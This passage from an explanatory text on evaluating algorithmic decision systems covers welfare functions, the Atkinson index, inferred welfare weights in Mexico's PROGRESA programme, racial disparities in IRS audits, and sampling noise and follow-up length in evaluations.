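One choice is whose welfare to count. Kasy asks whether this means citizens, residents, everyone alive or future generations too. Similarly, an employment service could count only its own jobseekers or the whole workforce. Kasy and Abebe show that, to a first approximation, the change in a measure for a large population is the average contribution of the people the system covers multiplied by their share of that population. If a system covers 2% of workers, even large effects on them will barely change a national figure.

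### Turning many incomes into one number

A social welfare function combines everyone's welfare into one number. A common kind is the average of v(Y) in Kasy's formula for comparing decision rules, where v is concave (it rises more slowly as income grows) to favour the worse-off. If v is the logarithm, for example, an extra euro for someone with an income of 10 euros counts twice as much as one for someone with an income of 20.

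An average of logarithms is hard to interpret, so economists often convert it into the *equally distributed equivalent*. This is the income that would produce the same social welfare if everybody had it. For a range of concave functions it is

EDE = (average of y^(1 − β))^(1 / (1 − β))

where y is a person's income and β is how strongly the evaluator dislikes inequality. An extra euro for one person counts 2^β times as much as an extra euro for someone with twice the income. If β is 0, the EDE is the ordinary mean, and if β is 1, it is the geometric mean. The Atkinson index, which the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970, is the proportion by which the EDE falls short of the mean:

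A = 1 − EDE / mean

Suppose two people have yearly incomes of €10,000 and €20,000 under the old procedure, and €8,000 and €24,000 under the new system.

| Measure | Old procedure | New system | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (β = 0) | 15 | 16 | New |
| EDE, β = 0.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | New |
| EDE, β = 1 | 14.1 | 13.9 | Old |
| EDE, β = 2 | 13.3 | 12.0 | Old |
| Minimum | 10 | 8 | Old |
| Atkinson index, β = 1 | 5.7% | 13.4% | Old |

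As with the two lending rules earlier, the verdict depends on the pattern and, for a prioritarian, on how much extra weight the poorer person gets. The two procedures tie when β is about 0.77. At that value, an extra euro for someone with half the income counts about 1.7 times as much. Anyone who gives the poorer person more weight than this should prefer the old procedure.

Used alone, the Atkinson index is open to the levelling-down objection. If both incomes fell to 8, the index would be zero, the best possible score, while the EDE would fall to 8 and show the loss. Setting β at 1 or more also creates a practical problem, because the EDE for the whole group is then zero if a single person has no income. Some jobseekers report no income, so an evaluator would do better to measure household consumption, which is rarely zero.

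In *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, Hanna and Olken (2018) used a concave welfare function and data from Indonesia and Peru to compare ways of giving out cash. Governments often choose recipients with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from traits such as housing quality. The formula makes many mistakes, but Hanna and Olken found that targeting could still produce substantially more welfare than sharing the same budget among everyone, because the poor households it reaches get much more.

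An invented example shows why. Twenty poor households have an income of 10 each, and 80 others have 40 each. The government has 200 to spend, and can either give 2 to everyone or give 10 each to 20 households. Suppose its formula picks 14 poor households and 6 of the others. The total gain in log income is then 11.0 with targeting and 7.5 with the universal payment. By that measure, targeting does better as long as the formula picks at least 7 of the 20 poor households. But under maximin the universal payment is better, because the six poor households that the formula misses stay at 10 instead of rising to 12.

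### Choosing without knowing who one will be

One argument for a concave function comes from a thought experiment. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) ask a designer to imagine being one of the people a system will affect, without knowing which one. A cautious person in this position would care about both the average benefit and the risk of ending up with very little. Heidari and colleagues therefore score a system by the average of b^α, where b is a person's benefit and α is between 0 and 1, with lower values representing more caution.

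Suppose one system gives five people 0.8 each and another gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. An inequality index ranks the equal system higher, and so does maximin, because the worst-off person gets 0.8 rather than 0.78. But most people choosing behind a veil of ignorance would presumably accept a small risk of losing 0.02 for a good chance of gaining much more. With α = 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is 0.80 for the equal system and 0.99 for the unequal one.

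Heidari and colleagues also prove that when two systems have the same average benefit, their measure ranks them in the same order as the Atkinson index with β = 1 − α. If the averages differ, the two measures can rank the systems differently.

The weak point in Heidari and colleagues' approach is the measure of benefit they put into the formula, which compares a person's prediction with the true outcome. In their experiment with the COMPAS data on reoffending, a correct prediction is worth 1, a mistake in the person's favour 1.5 and a mistake against them 0. By this measure the best system gives everyone a favourable prediction, so they use it only as a minimum standard that an otherwise accurate model has to meet. In lending, the measure would count a loan to someone who then defaults as the best possible result for that person. The formula works just as well with measured incomes, which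 avoid this problem.

### Stating, surveying or inferring the weights

A welfare weight is how much one person's gain counts in a welfare function relative to another's. Choosing β sets these weights by income, but an evaluator could also give extra weight to disabled people, for example.

The simplest approach is to state the weights openly, so that anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation with their own. Kasy and Abebe's guide to auditing algorithms puts the choice of weights, outcome and population before any analysis, which also makes it harder to pick whichever weights give the most convenient result. As a default, they suggest reporting the effect on every percentile of the distribution, so that readers can apply different weights.

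Another approach is to infer the weights under which an existing rule would be best for society, as Hu and Chen did for lending by credit score. Kasy and Abebe treat these inferred weights as a measure of social power.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, inferred the weights behind PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month. Within poor villages, a poverty score ranked households for the programme. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join early, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then looked for the weights that would best explain the ranking, using the model

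value of paying a household = welfare weight × (fixed value + Σ impact weight × effect on outcome)

The outcomes were consumption (in logarithms), children's sick days and missed school days.

The score ranked indigenous households well above others of similar income, size and education. But indigenous households also gained more from the payments, and after allowing for this, Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking implied a slightly lower weight for them than for other households. The table shows some of the published estimates as relative weights, where 1 means the same weight as an otherwise similar household without that feature. The last column comes from a 2023 survey that asked 429 Mexican residents whom such a programme should favour.

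| Household | Implied by the 1999 score | Implied by the 2003 score | Residents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

(The income weights come on top of the priority that logarithms already give to households with low consumption.)

The 1999 score penalised education much more than residents thought it should, which would matter to officials who wanted to match public opinion. The weights on outcomes also affect which households get priority. If officials had valued only school attendance, the programme would have given priority to households with higher incomes, because attendance improved more among their children.

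Inferred weights depend heavily on the model. Measuring consumption in pesos instead of logarithms raised the implied weight for indigenous households above that for others. The method also assumes that some features, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much the household gains but are not something officials value in themselves. Officials may also have been wrong about who would benefit, in which case the weights reflect their mistakes as well as their values.

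Even a perfect estimate of the weights a rule implies would not show whether those weights are just. If a racist agency chose the recipients, the inferred weights would reflect its racism. Surveys have a milder version of this problem, because most respondents belong to the majority and may undervalue everyone else. The Mexican survey was also too imprecise to show whether residents wanted to give poorer households any extra weight. Stating the weights explicitly seems the best way to reach a verdict. The other two methods can then be used to check whether the stated weights conflict with public opinion or with what the organisation actually does.

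### Estimating a gap when nobody recorded race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has no data on taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless estimates how often the IRS audits Black and non-Black taxpayers, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

They first used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The *probabilistic estimator* counts a taxpayer with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, then compares the two groups' weighted average audit rates. The *linear estimator* fits a straight line to audit rates against these probabilities and takes the difference between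 the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1.

An invented example shows how both can be wrong. Two neighbourhoods have equal populations, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black.

| | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Audit rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% Black neighbourhood | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 20% Black neighbourhood | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Both | 2.24% | 1.06% | 1.65% |

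The true gap is 1.18 percentage points, but the researcher sees only the last column. The probabilistic estimator gives (0.8 × 2.1 + 0.2 × 1.2) − (0.2 × 2.1 + 0.8 × 1.2) = 0.54 points. This is too low because the estimator assigns the same audit rate to Black and non-Black people in the same neighbourhood. The linear estimator gives (2.1 − 1.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.5 points. This is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race, when part of that difference applies to residents of every race.

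Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. First, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, Black taxpayers must be audited at least as often as others on average. Second, among taxpayers of the same race, those with higher estimated probabilities must be audited at least as often on average as those with lower ones. Both conditions held when the researchers checked them on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Without such conditions, the researchers could not have determined from names and addresses even which group the IRS audited more.

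The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants, so the gap did not arise only because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit.

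The IRS selects most of these audits automatically and without using race. To find the cause, the researchers simulated other selection rules on nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random, which avoids the selective labels problem. The table shows the share of EITC claimants audited under each rule, using the probabilistic estimator and holding the total number of audits fixed.

| Returns selected for audit | Black claimants | Non-Black claimants |
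|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of what to predict therefore seems to explain much of the gap. The IRS's main selection program looked for people claiming credits they weren't entitled to, often because a child didn't meet the rules, and such errors were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest underpayments came mostly from people hiding business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Looking for all underpayment would recover more money but make audits much more expensive, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

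Switching rules would reverse the gap, so it would not produce equality either. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how an audit affects people, which the study doesn't measure. In about two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants, the IRS holds the refund until the audit ends. A year's delay could harm a parent with no savings much more than someone with a profitable business. A welfare analysis would need the decision effect of an audit in each group as well as the audit rates.

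The study influenced the IRS. In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) described changes to how it selects EITC returns for audit and promised to publish the results of two pilots. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), confirms that the IRS cut the number of EITC audits and introduced a new scoring model. But as of May 2025 the pilots had no results, and the IRS had not decided what reduction in the racial gap would count as success. TIGTA recommended that the IRS define a measure, and the IRS agreed.

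### Inequality within groups

A group's EDE reflects inequality among its members, while its average does not. Suppose everyone in group R has an income of 15, while half of group B has 5 and the other half has 25. Both groups average 15, but with β = 1, the EDE is 15 in R and 11.2 in B.

Kasy and Abebe found something similar when they estimated how different risk scores would affect time in jail for defendants in the COMPAS data. Under the actual scores, Black defendants spent an estimated 53 days in jail on average and white defendants 29. They then replaced the scores with a perfect predictor of reoffending, which satisfies predictive parity. The gap between the groups stayed at about 23 days. But the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of defendants, rose from 25 days to 60, and average time in jail rose from 44 days to 57. An evaluator who looked only at the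 racial gap would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. (These estimates rely on unconfoundedness, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.)

Splitting the population into smaller groups, such as young Black men, reveals some of this inequality. Calculating the EDE from individual incomes within each group is better, because it captures differences that don't follow any recorded feature. The deployment effect on a group is then the change in its EDE between the old procedure and the new system.

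### Noise and small groups

Suppose a system raises the share of a group's members who fall behind on rent from 20% to 22%. That would be 2,000 more people in a group of 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 6,500 members of the group under each procedure:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

If the group makes up 5% of applicants, a simple random sample would need about 130,000 applicants under each procedure to include enough of its members. Sampling more heavily from small groups reduces this number. Detecting a two-point difference between the system's effects on two groups is harder still, and takes roughly 13,000 people from each group under each procedure, or 52,000 in total.

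A finding of no significant effect on a small group is weak evidence that the system did not harm that group, so evaluators should also report the confidence interval. An estimated rise of 1 point with an interval from −5 to +7 is consistent with a fall of 5 points, which would be a very serious harm.

Noise also makes inequality look larger than it is. Suppose everybody's true income is 15, but survey errors make half of them appear to have 10 and half 20. The Atkinson index with β = 1 would be 5.7%, although there is no inequality. If the errors are similar under both procedures, they distort a comparison between the procedures less than they distort either figure alone.

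Sampling error can make group averages differ even when the groups are equally well off. Suppose 80% of people have enough to live on in each of ten groups, and the evaluator surveys 100 people per group. Each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 74% and the highest about 86%, a gap of 12 points between groups that are doing equally well. With 1,000 people per group, the average gap would still be about 4 points.

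Sampling error is a particular problem under maximin, where the evaluator looks at the worst-off group. The group with the lowest estimate probably had some bad luck in the sample, so its estimate will tend to be too low and to rise in the next survey. If the group at 74% gets a new system and a second survey finds 80%, the system will seem to have helped even if it did nothing.

One solution is to split the sample, using one half to pick the worst-off group and the other half to estimate its level. This removes the bias from the estimate, though the evaluator may still have picked the wrong group. Another is to pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, with a stronger pull on smaller groups. This usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it can hide a small group that really is doing very badly. Evaluators can also correct the variance between groups by subtracting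 the part they would expect from sampling error alone. In the example with 100 people per group, that is 4² = 16 squared percentage points.

### How long to follow people

Measured inequality also depends on the period covered. Suppose one person has 10 this year and 20 next year, and another has 20 this year and 10 next year. The Atkinson index is 5.7% in each year but zero over the two years together. Under a theory about whole lives, nothing is wrong, but under a sufficiency view that requires everyone to have at least 12 at all times, one person has too little each year. The sufficiency view seems better if that person can't borrow to get through the bad year.

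A short follow-up can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a training course costs people €2,000 in lost earnings during the first year and raises their income by €1,000 in each of the next four. They are €2,000 better off after five years, but the course would look like a failure after one. Evaluations of cash transfers can have the same problem. Björkegren and colleagues point out that families may consume less now to invest for the long term, and the paper's welfare measure includes only consumption. Early gains can also fade, as they did in the French trial of help for young jobseekers.

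Waiting five years for results isn't always practical, because the organisation may have replaced the system by then, so evaluators often use a short-term outcome to predict the long-term one. Suppose older records show that jobseekers who are in work after six months earn €18,000 in the fifth year, compared with €12,000 for those who aren't. If a new system raises employment at six months by 5 percentage points, the predicted gain in fifth-year earnings is 5% × €6,000 = €300 per person.

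This prediction requires the system to affect later earnings only through employment at six months, and a job at six months to be worth as much as it was in the older records. Both conditions can fail if the system raises employment by pushing people into temporary work. If the additional jobs lead to only €13,000 in the fifth year, the true gain is €50. The stand-in would also leave out any lasting benefit from skills learned in training, because someone still on a course at six months counts as out of work.

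A stand-in may be worth different amounts in different groups. If having a job at six months adds €6,000 to fifth-year earnings in group R but only €3,000 in group B, a rise of 5 percentage points in employment in each group would add €300 per person in R and €150 in B. An evaluator who looked only at employment would report that the system had treated the groups equally well, even though it had widened the gap in later earnings by €150. Estimating the stand-in's value separately for each group would avoid this mistake, but it requires old records with long follow-up for both groups. An organisation can also follow a random sample of people under each procedure for the full five years and correct its early estimates when the results arrive.
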